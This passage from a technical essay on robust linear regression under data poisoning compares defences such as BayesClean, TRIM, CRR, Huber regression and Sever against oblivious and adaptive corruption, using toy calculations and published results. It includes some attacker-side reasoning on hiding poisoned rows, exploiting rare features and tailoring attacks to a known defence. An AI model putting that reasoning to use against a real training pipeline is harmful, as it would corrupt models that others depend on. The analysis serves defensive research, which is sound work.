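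Hidden poison raises the number of trusted rows a learner needs. With noise of 0.1, a slope estimated from m trusted toy rows has a standard error of about 0.17/√m. The hidden attack moves the slope by 0.086, so the learner needs about 16 trusted rows for that shift to be twice the standard error.

### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues proposed their own defence, BayesClean, which needs neither trusted rows nor the number of false ones. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, a model that treats the weights as uncertain and gives each prediction a variance as well as a mean. For a row with features x, the predictive variance is

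σ*² = 1/β + xᵀΣx

Here 1/β is the noise variance, which the method estimates from the training data, and Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights. More data normally shrink the second term. But false rows that are inconsistent with the clean ones increase the estimated noise, so the predictive variance can grow as the attacker adds them.

BayesClean fits this model once to all the rows. It accepts rows close to the predictive mean μ, flags those further out for inspection and rejects the furthest. The printed rule accepts a row if |y| ≤ |μ + c₁σ*|, which is not an interval around μ. With μ = −2, σ* = 1 and c₁ = 0.5, it would reject a row whose response was exactly the predicted −2. The accompanying explanation implies the rule |y − μ| ≤ c₁σ*.

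In the experiments, the limits were c₁ = 0.5 for accepting a row and c₂ = 1.5 for rejecting it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also discarded the rows flagged between these limits, so only c₁ mattered. If the residuals are Gaussian and the data are clean, 38% of rows fall within half a standard deviation, so BayesClean discards 62%, more than the 40% they set for its competitors. The learner doesn't have to specify how many rows to discard, but the choice of c₁ largely determines the number.

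For the toy data with noise of 0.1, large n and α = 0.25, the table gives the test error that each attack adds beyond the noise, using the interval rule.

| Defence | 25 rows at (1, 0.8) | 25 rows at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0024 | 0.0612 |
| TRIM, given the true number | 0.0064 | 0 |
| BayesClean, c₁ = 0.5 | 0.0020 | 0.0149 |

BayesClean removes every false row in both cases, but it centres the band on the poisoned fit. It therefore keeps only the genuine rows close to that fit, and refitting to them preserves much of the error. Against the hidden rows, BayesClean keeps 38% of the genuine data and removes less than a fifth of the added error. It still does better than TRIM, which increases the error. With c₁ = 1.5, the band would include all the hidden rows, and the added error would rise to 0.0042, higher than with no defence.

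On the real data, BayesClean's gain was more stable than those of TRIM, SEVER and Proda, and it sometimes increased with the poisoning rate. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report that BayesClean was competitive at low rates when κ = 1, and better than most of the other defences above about 20% to 30% poison, even when the attacker tried to hide. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss false rows at a poisoning rate of around 24%, even though it knew how many there were, while BayesClean still filtered them at 30%. BayesClean used the same limits, c₁ and c₂, for all four data sets and all poisoning rates. As a filter for neural networks, it was competitive in most cases, but some gains were negative.

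This evidence is encouraging for defence at high poisoning rates, where trimming is weakest. But BayesClean's designers tested it only against their own attack, which optimizes the poisoned rows against an undefended model. The comparison also favours BayesClean at high rates, because a defence that discards 40% of the rows cannot remove all the poison at a 45% poisoning rate, while BayesClean can discard every row outside its band.

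No published attack appears to be designed for BayesClean. The nearest work, *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025), attacks Bayesian inference by deleting and duplicating rows of data, and describes work on poisoning Bayesian methods as rare. An attacker could include BayesClean's filter in the bilevel problem and choose the rows that would do the most damage after filtering.

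On the toy data, the openly false rows at (1, 0) leave more than seven times as much error after BayesClean as the hidden rows do, even though BayesClean removes all of them. TRIM completely removes the effect of these rows. Hiding therefore works better against TRIM but worse against BayesClean, so an attacker who knows which defence the learner uses can do considerably more harm than the general attack does in these tests.

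## Guarantees against oblivious noise, tested against adaptive corruption

Some estimators provably recover the true coefficients even when most of the responses are wrong, and their estimation error shrinks to zero as the data grow. TRIM fails on the toy data at a poisoning rate of about 30%, but this is a different problem, because the proofs for majority corruption assume that the features are genuine and that the errors in the responses do not depend on them. When an adversary sees the data before choosing the errors, the proofs for efficient methods apply only if a small share of the data is corrupt, and some estimation error remains however many rows the learner collects.

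### One fifth of the responses altered

The toy data have n clean rows on y = x, with x spread evenly over [0,1], and the slope is fitted without an intercept. The adversary changes 20% of the responses without adding rows or changing feature values. An error of b in the response at x moves the OLS slope by xb/Σx².

Suppose first that a faulty instrument shifts a random fifth of the responses by 0.5, up or down with equal chance. The shifts cancel on average, so the mean fitted slope is 1. With 100 rows, the slope has a standard deviation of 0.039, which adds 0.0005 to the test MSE. With 10,000 rows, the variation adds a hundredth as much.

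Now suppose the instrument records 0 in a random fifth of the rows. Those rows add nothing to Σxy but still count in Σx², so the slope is 0.8 on average for any n. If an adversary instead puts the zeros in the fifth of rows with the largest x, only the rows below x = 0.8 add to Σxy, and the slope is 0.8³ = 0.512.

| 20% of responses altered | OLS slope | Added test MSE | Most the least-absolute-error fit can tolerate |
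|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric errors, random rows | 1 on average | 0.05/n | Nearly all rows |
| Zeros, random rows | 0.8 | 0.0133 | 50% |
| Zeros, rows with the largest x | 0.512 | 0.0794 | 29.3% |

The last column is for the fit that minimizes Σ|yᵢ − wxᵢ|. Lowering its slope from 1 to 1 − δ increases the absolute residual of each clean row by δx and reduces that of each zeroed row, which lies below the line, by δx. The slope therefore stays at 1 as long as the x values of the clean rows add up to more than those of the zeroed rows. If the zeroed rows are chosen at random, this holds until they make up 50% of the data.

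Suppose a share η of the rows, those with the largest x, have their responses set to zero. The clean rows lie below x = 1 − η, and their x values make up (1 − η)² of the total. This must exceed one half for the slope to stay unchanged, so η must be below 1 − 1/√2, or 29.3%. The calculation depends only on which side of the line each false response falls, not on the size of the error, so no other choice of false responses can move the slope at a lower share.

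Symmetric errors pull the slope in both directions and mostly cancel, leaving a net pull with a standard deviation of about √(ηn/3). The clean rows resist it with a total pull of (1 − η)n/2. To outweigh three standard deviations, they must make up 29% of 100 rows, 3.4% of 10,000 or 0.35% of a million, so the fit can tolerate errors in nearly every response if the sample is large enough.

The refit-and-trim loop also tolerates less corruption when the altered rows are chosen by their x values. If it starts from OLS and discards the true number of altered rows, it recovers the true slope when responses are set to zero in up to 50% of rows, chosen at random. If the zeros are instead placed in the rows with the largest x, a slope w below one half rises at the next refit only if 16w² − 24w + 7 < 0, that is, w > 0.396. The initial OLS slope is (1 − η)³, so the loop recovers up to η = 26.5%.

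### Estimators for oblivious errors

The theory uses the model y = x·w* + ε + b, where ε is ordinary noise with standard deviation σ and b is nonzero in a fraction η of the n rows. With d coefficients and no corruption, OLS has error of order σ√(d/n). An estimator is consistent if its error goes to zero as n grows.

Bhatia, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2017), in *Consistent Robust Regression*, gave what they describe as the first efficient estimator that stays consistent with a fixed share of corrupt responses. The features are Gaussian, and the adversary chooses b without knowing the features, the noise or w*, but may make its entries arbitrarily large. Their algorithm, CRR, estimates b instead of discarding rows:

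1. Subtract the current estimate of b from the responses and fit OLS to all the rows.
2. Compute the residuals of the original responses from this fit.
3. Keep the k largest residuals as the new estimate of b, and set the rest of it to zero.

When the learner sets k to at least twice the true number of corrupt responses, the error is of order σ√(d/n), the same order as without corruption. According to Suggala and colleagues, the proof holds only when at most 1% of responses are corrupt.

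Any fit at which CRR stops is also one at which the refit-and-trim loop stops, if both set aside the same number of rows. When CRR stops, each flagged row's corrected response lies exactly on the fitted plane, so the row does not affect the fit. The result is the OLS fit to the unflagged rows, which are the rows with the smallest residuals. CRR's better guarantee comes from assuming a weaker adversary and from a finer proof, and CRR has no special protection against a trap such as many copies of (1, 0).

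When the corrupt share η is large, these loops can get stuck at bad stopping points even if the errors are oblivious. Suggala and colleagues proved that a loop with a fixed cut-off, such as TORRENT or CRR, cannot be consistent as η approaches 1. Their algorithm, AdaCRR, resets the cut-off each round and adds randomness to escape those points. For Gaussian features, its error is about σ√(d/n)/(1 − η), up to logarithmic factors.

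AdaCRR tolerates a corrupt share of up to 1 − c/log log n for some constant c. This limit approaches 100% very slowly as the number of rows, n, grows. If c were 1, it would be 62% for a million rows and 67% for a billion. A slightly weaker error bound allows a share of up to 1 − c/log n, or 93% for a million rows if c is again 1.

d'Orsi and colleagues got much closer to 100% with an old estimator. They minimize Huber's loss, which in their version turns linear for residuals above 2. They count a row as clean if its error is at most 1 in size, and they need n to be at least a constant times d/(1 − η)². The error is then of order

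√(d/n) / (1 − η)

A rough version of the argument explains this rate. At the true coefficients, a corrupt row's pull on the fit is at most twice its feature values, however large its error. Since the errors are independent of the features, the pulls point in random directions and add up to only about √(dn). The clean rows resist in proportion to their number, (1 − η)n. Dividing the total pull by this resistance gives the rate.

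The rate is optimal up to a constant. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10 leaves roughly a tenth of the rows with errors below 1, and no method can achieve an error below order 10√(d/n) on such data. A sample with 10% clean rows therefore allows about the same accuracy as one in which every row has ten times the noise. The result also covers noise without a finite mean, such as Cauchy noise, because rows in the tail of the distribution can be treated as corrupted.

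### What the oblivious proofs ask of the data

Independence of errors and features is not always enough for a guarantee. The Huber result has two versions. In the first, the errors are fixed before the features are drawn from a zero-mean Gaussian distribution. In the second, the features are fixed and the errors must be independent and symmetric around zero.

The toy example needs symmetric errors because its features are all positive. If a random fifth of the responses are each 0.5 too high, the OLS slope through the origin rises to 1.15 on average, and more data does not help. Adding an intercept would remove this bias from the slope, but predictions would be 0.1 too high everywhere.

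The version with fixed features also needs information about every coefficient to be spread over many rows. No set of C·d/(1 − η)² rows may hold more than 90% of the length of any combination of the feature columns, where C is an unstated constant. A category that appears in only a few rows violates this, because its 0/1 column is zero everywhere else. In the house-price data, with 276 coefficients and 10% corruption, each category would need more than 341·C houses, and the 2018 experiments had about 467 training rows. d'Orsi and colleagues show that some such condition is unavoidable, so a rare feature such as the lake view is vulnerable even to errors not aimed at it.

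For Gaussian features, they also propose a simple method that runs in linear time. For each coefficient j, the learner takes the median of yᵢ/xᵢⱼ over the rows, subtracts the resulting predictions and repeats with fresh rows. On the noise-free toy data, every clean row has a ratio of 1, so the median is 1 as long as the clean rows are a majority, wherever the false rows lie. For example, adding 99 copies of (1, 0) to 100 clean rows leaves it unchanged. With several features, the terms for the other coefficients add noise to each ratio. The method relies on the Gaussian distribution to make that noise cancel, which an attacker who chooses the features can prevent.

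### Why the error stops shrinking

An adversary who sees the data can add errors that make it look as if it came from different coefficients. Suppose the toy responses have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. Changing the slope from 1 to 1.1 moves the response at x by 0.1x, which is at most one standard deviation. Averaged over x, the response distributions for the two slopes overlap by about 80%. An adversary who replaces the 20% that do not overlap can make a sample with slope 1 look like a clean sample with slope 1.1.

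A learner given such a sample cannot tell whether the slope is 1.1 and the data are clean, or the slope is 1 and a fifth of the responses are false. Any estimate of the slope is off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases. More rows do not help, because the adversary alters a fifth of those too. The gap the adversary can hide is roughly proportional to ησ, which agrees with the lower bound of order ησ that Suggala and colleagues give for adaptive corruption. An oblivious adversary cannot hide the gap this way, because errors that imitate a steeper line must grow with x.

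Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, proved that trimming comes close to this floor. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, their method is the refit-and-trim loop with one extra step. The learner first discards the share η of rows with the largest responses in absolute value, then starts the loop from coefficients of zero. The adversary inspects the whole sample and replaces any ηn responses. The error is at most of order

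ση log(1/η)

The first proofs for the same loop gave an error of order σ, which does not improve as the corrupt share η falls. Later work lowered this to order σ√η. At η = 1%, the σ√η bound is 0.1σ and the new theorem's is 0.046σ, each times an unstated constant, and the floor is of order 0.01σ. The new theorem needs on the order of d/η² rows, or 100,000 rows for ten coefficients at this η. Beyond that, the corruption limits the accuracy, and more data improves it little.

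The proof shows that every point at which the loop nearly stops lies close to the true coefficients, so the loop does not have to find the global optimum. This holds only for η below some small constant and for features with thin-tailed distributions. The lake-view column fails the second condition because it is 0 in 95% of rows and 1 in the rest, so the 1s become extreme outliers once the learner scales the column to unit variance. The theorem is therefore consistent with TRIM's failure on those houses.

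Oliveira and Resende (2023), in *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression*, removed the need for thin tails and let the adversary replace whole rows, including the features. For each pair of candidate models f and g, their estimator computes the difference between the models' squared errors on every row, discards the largest and smallest differences, and averages the rest. It then picks the f whose worst average against any g is best.

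The error caused by corruption then grows like η^(1−1/p), where p is the number of finite moments of the data. At η = 1%, this factor is 0.1 for p = 2 and 0.032 for p = 4, and it approaches 0.01 as p grows. Heavy tails thus raise the lowest achievable error, because the adversary's rows are harder to distinguish from genuine extreme rows. Oliveira and Resende show that no method can improve on this dependence on η.

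The theorem guarantees little in practice. Its constant is 49,152, and for Gaussian features its conditions require η to be below about 0.4%. The exact estimator is also too slow to compute, so the experiments use an alternating heuristic that lacks the guarantee.

### When the features are false too

The error bound that Awasthi and colleagues prove for altered responses does not hold when the features may also be false. On the toy data, a single row at (100, 0) makes the refit-and-trim loop fail. To handle false features, Awasthi and colleagues filter the features without looking at the responses, then run the same loop, and they recover the same bound. The filter needs the true covariance matrix of the clean features.

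Knowing the true covariance helps because false rows with leverage change the covariance of the observed features. In the clean toy data the mean of x² is 0.333. Adding 25 copies of (1, 0) to 100 rows raises it to 0.467. A learner who knows the true value can tell that too many rows lie at the right-hand end, but one who estimates the covariance from the poisoned data has no reference value to compare it with. A large set of genuine feature vectors without responses would supply that reference, and such data are often cheaper than labelled rows.

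*Sever* uses neither trusted features nor a known covariance. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) is a method for any learner that minimizes a sum of losses, and it looks for outliers among the gradients of those losses:

1. Fit the model to the current rows.
2. Compute, for each row, the gradient of its loss with respect to the coefficients.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
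4. Score each row by its squared deviation from the mean gradient in that direction, remove rows with high scores and refit.

For least squares, a row's gradient is its features times its residual. This product also determines how far an added row moves the fit, so SEVER ignores a large residual at x = 0, where it can do no harm. Adding 25 copies of (1, 0) to 100 clean toy rows gives an OLS slope of 0.571. The false rows then have gradients of 0.571, while the clean rows' gradients lie between −0.429 and 0, so SEVER removes the false rows first.

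SEVER still depends on the poisoned fit. In the lake-view example, the real houses with a view lie about 0.44 from the undefended fit, and the false ones lie about 0.36 from it. Both groups have identical features, so the real houses have larger gradients and SEVER removes them first, as TRIM does.

Sever's guarantee holds when the clean data are not too heavy-tailed. In a test on a drug-design data set, where a linear regression predicts protein activity and 10% of the data are corrupt, Sever had a test MSE of 1.42, which is 15% higher than the 1.23 of a model trained on clean data. Simpler outlier detectors had MSEs between 1.51 and 2.33, or 23% to 89% higher. On spam emails with 1% corruption, Sever's classification error was 7.3%, compared with 3% on clean data and at least 13.4% for the alternatives.

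These figures support the claim that SEVER filters better than its rivals at low corruption rates. Some damage remains, as the theory predicts for an adversary who sees the data.

### The same estimator under both kinds of corruption

Few experiments test the same estimator against both random errors and errors chosen to do harm. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. A linear regression predicts the cost of each edge in a 4 × 4 grid from 20 features, and a solver then picks the route across the grid with the lowest predicted cost. The paper measures harm by regret, the extra true cost of the chosen route over the best one.

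The researchers corrupted the costs of randomly chosen training rows in two ways. One added Gaussian noise to every edge cost in 20% of the rows. The other shifted the costs in 40% of the rows by a fixed distance, in the direction that most easily changes which route is cheapest. The trimmed fit discarded the rows with the largest residuals in three rounds, and was given the true share of corrupt rows. All the fits also used 100 clean rows. The table gives the mean regret over 50 runs.

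| Fit | Gaussian errors, 20% of rows | Directional errors, 40% of rows |
|---|---|---|
| OLS, uncorrupted data | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| OLS, corrupted data | 0.960 | 0.859 |
| Huber | 0.927 | 0.873 |
| Trimmed least squares | 0.854 | 0.898 |

Under Gaussian errors, trimming removed 79% of the added regret and beat every other method in the comparison. Under directional errors, trimming more than doubled the added regret and did worse than undefended OLS in 84% of the runs. Huber regression also went from reducing the added regret to increasing it. According to Zhang, Amin and Perakis, trimming discarded clean rows as often as corrupt ones under directional errors.

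The reversal is real, but the direction of the errors is only one possible cause. The grid has 24 edges and the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 2 on each, so a typical Gaussian error had a length of almost 10, compared with 1.5 for the directional shift. Trimming ranks rows by the length of their residuals, so it would probably have missed errors of length 1.5 in a random direction too. The directional test also doubled the corrupt share, so the trimmed fit discarded twice as many rows. A control with short errors in random directions, at the same share, would separate these effects.

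The directional errors were also far from the worst case. They depended on the true costs, but they fell in random rows and were not optimized to harm the regression or defeat the trimming. They raised the regret of undefended OLS by only 0.033. In another test, the researchers moved the costs just far enough to change the best route in each corrupted row, within a small budget. On random linear programs, these targeted errors were too small to matter. They raised the regret of OLS from 0.3513 to 0.3522, well within the statistical error, and no defence made a difference.

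Oliveira and Resende tested their trimmed-mean heuristic, OLS and a method based on medians of group means under two forms of corruption. In one set-up, they picked random rows and set every feature to 1 and the response to 10,000. OLS did very badly, and the trimmed method tended to perform best at moderate levels of corruption.

In the other set-up, about 70% of the rows had features of zero, so they carried no information about the slope. The adversary set the features of informative rows to zero as well and changed their responses to match. OLS did at least as well as the robust methods in most cases, because those methods treated the few remaining informative rows as outliers.

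This comparison changes the clean data along with the corruption, so it does not isolate the effect of targeting. The targeted rows have zero features and a response of pure noise, which is consistent with the true model, so the adversary removed information without introducing bias. The test does show that a robust method can help the adversary by discarding rare but genuine rows, as happens with the lake-view houses.

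Huber regression shows the largest gap between guarantee and test result, though the two come from separate studies. d'Orsi and colleagues proved it optimal, up to constants, when oblivious errors affect nearly all the responses. In the 2018 tests on house prices, the attacker chose the features of the poisoned rows as well as their responses. There, the OptP attack raised Huber regression's error to almost 200 times the clean level with at most a fifth of the rows poisoned. The house data have few rows per coefficient, which probably made the failure worse.

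Conversely, in simulations by Suggala and colleagues, methods built for adaptive corruption failed to recover the coefficients when oblivious errors affected nearly all the responses. A guarantee against adaptive corruption also covers oblivious errors, but only up to the share of corruption for which it was proved.

### When errors really are oblivious

Most bad data comes from accidents, not from someone who has studied the training set. Instruments drift, clerks misplace decimal points and software mixes up units. Bhatia, Kamalaruban and colleagues give the example of a camera in which a few pixels stop responding. Such errors are systematic, so Gaussian noise is a poor model for them, but the fault does not depend on what the camera photographs, as an adaptive model would allow.

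A learner who prepares for adaptive corruption has proven guarantees only up to perhaps 1% of bad rows, must accept an error that does not vanish as the sample grows, and may discard a quarter of the data as a precaution. If the errors are in fact oblivious, these precautions are unnecessary, and the learner could use a sample in which most of the responses are wrong and get more accurate as rows are added. For an old archive with many faulty readings, the choice of corruption model can determine whether the data are usable.

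The learner can sometimes arrange for the errors to be independent of the features. Suppose a factory miscalibrates a batch of meters, each by a fixed amount, before anyone decides where they will go. If the electricity company then assigns the meters to houses at random, the errors cannot depend on the features of the houses. The same holds in a drug trial that assigns doses at random, if the people recording the results do not know the doses and their mistakes do not depend on the results. Some attackers are also oblivious in this sense. Suggala and colleagues mention fraudulent clicks and ratings, and a fraudster who sells the same five-star rating to any customer may know nothing about the other data.

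The weakness of this case is that the error's size, as well as its position, must be independent of the features. A sensor stuck at 0 makes an error equal to minus the true value, which depends on the features. On the toy data with noise of 0.1, zeros in a random fifth of the rows pull the least-absolute-error slope to about 0.95, and a larger sample does not correct it. The identical rating has the same defect, since its error is the gap between five stars and the rating the product deserves.

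Other accidental faults concentrate where leverage is highest. If a meter cannot record anything above 0.8, its errors all fall in the fifth of the toy rows with the largest x, where an adversary would also put them, and the OLS slope drops to 0.944. These errors depend on the features as closely as an attacker's would.

Deliberate poisoning fits the oblivious model even less well. An attacker who can submit complete rows chooses the features and responses together, and none of the three oblivious guarantees allows false features. Keeping the training set secret does not make the oblivious assumption true, because an attacker can place rows at (1, 0) without seeing the data.

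A practitioner therefore needs to check whether the errors in the responses are independent of the features and whether the features are genuine. The training data alone cannot settle this, as the sample that imitates a slope of 1.1 shows. It can help to know who or what produced each wrong value and what that person or device had access to at the time.

Measuring some responses again gives firmer evidence. Suppose a fifth of the toy responses are wrong and the learner re-measures 50 random rows, which should turn up about ten errors. If all ten lie above x = 0.8, chance would produce that pattern about once in ten million. The learner should also plot the size of each correction against the features, because a sensor that sticks at 0 at random positions can be detected only from the sizes. This check works for faults that are common and clearly larger than the noise, but gives little evidence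 about a handful of false rows or errors small enough to look like ordinary variation.
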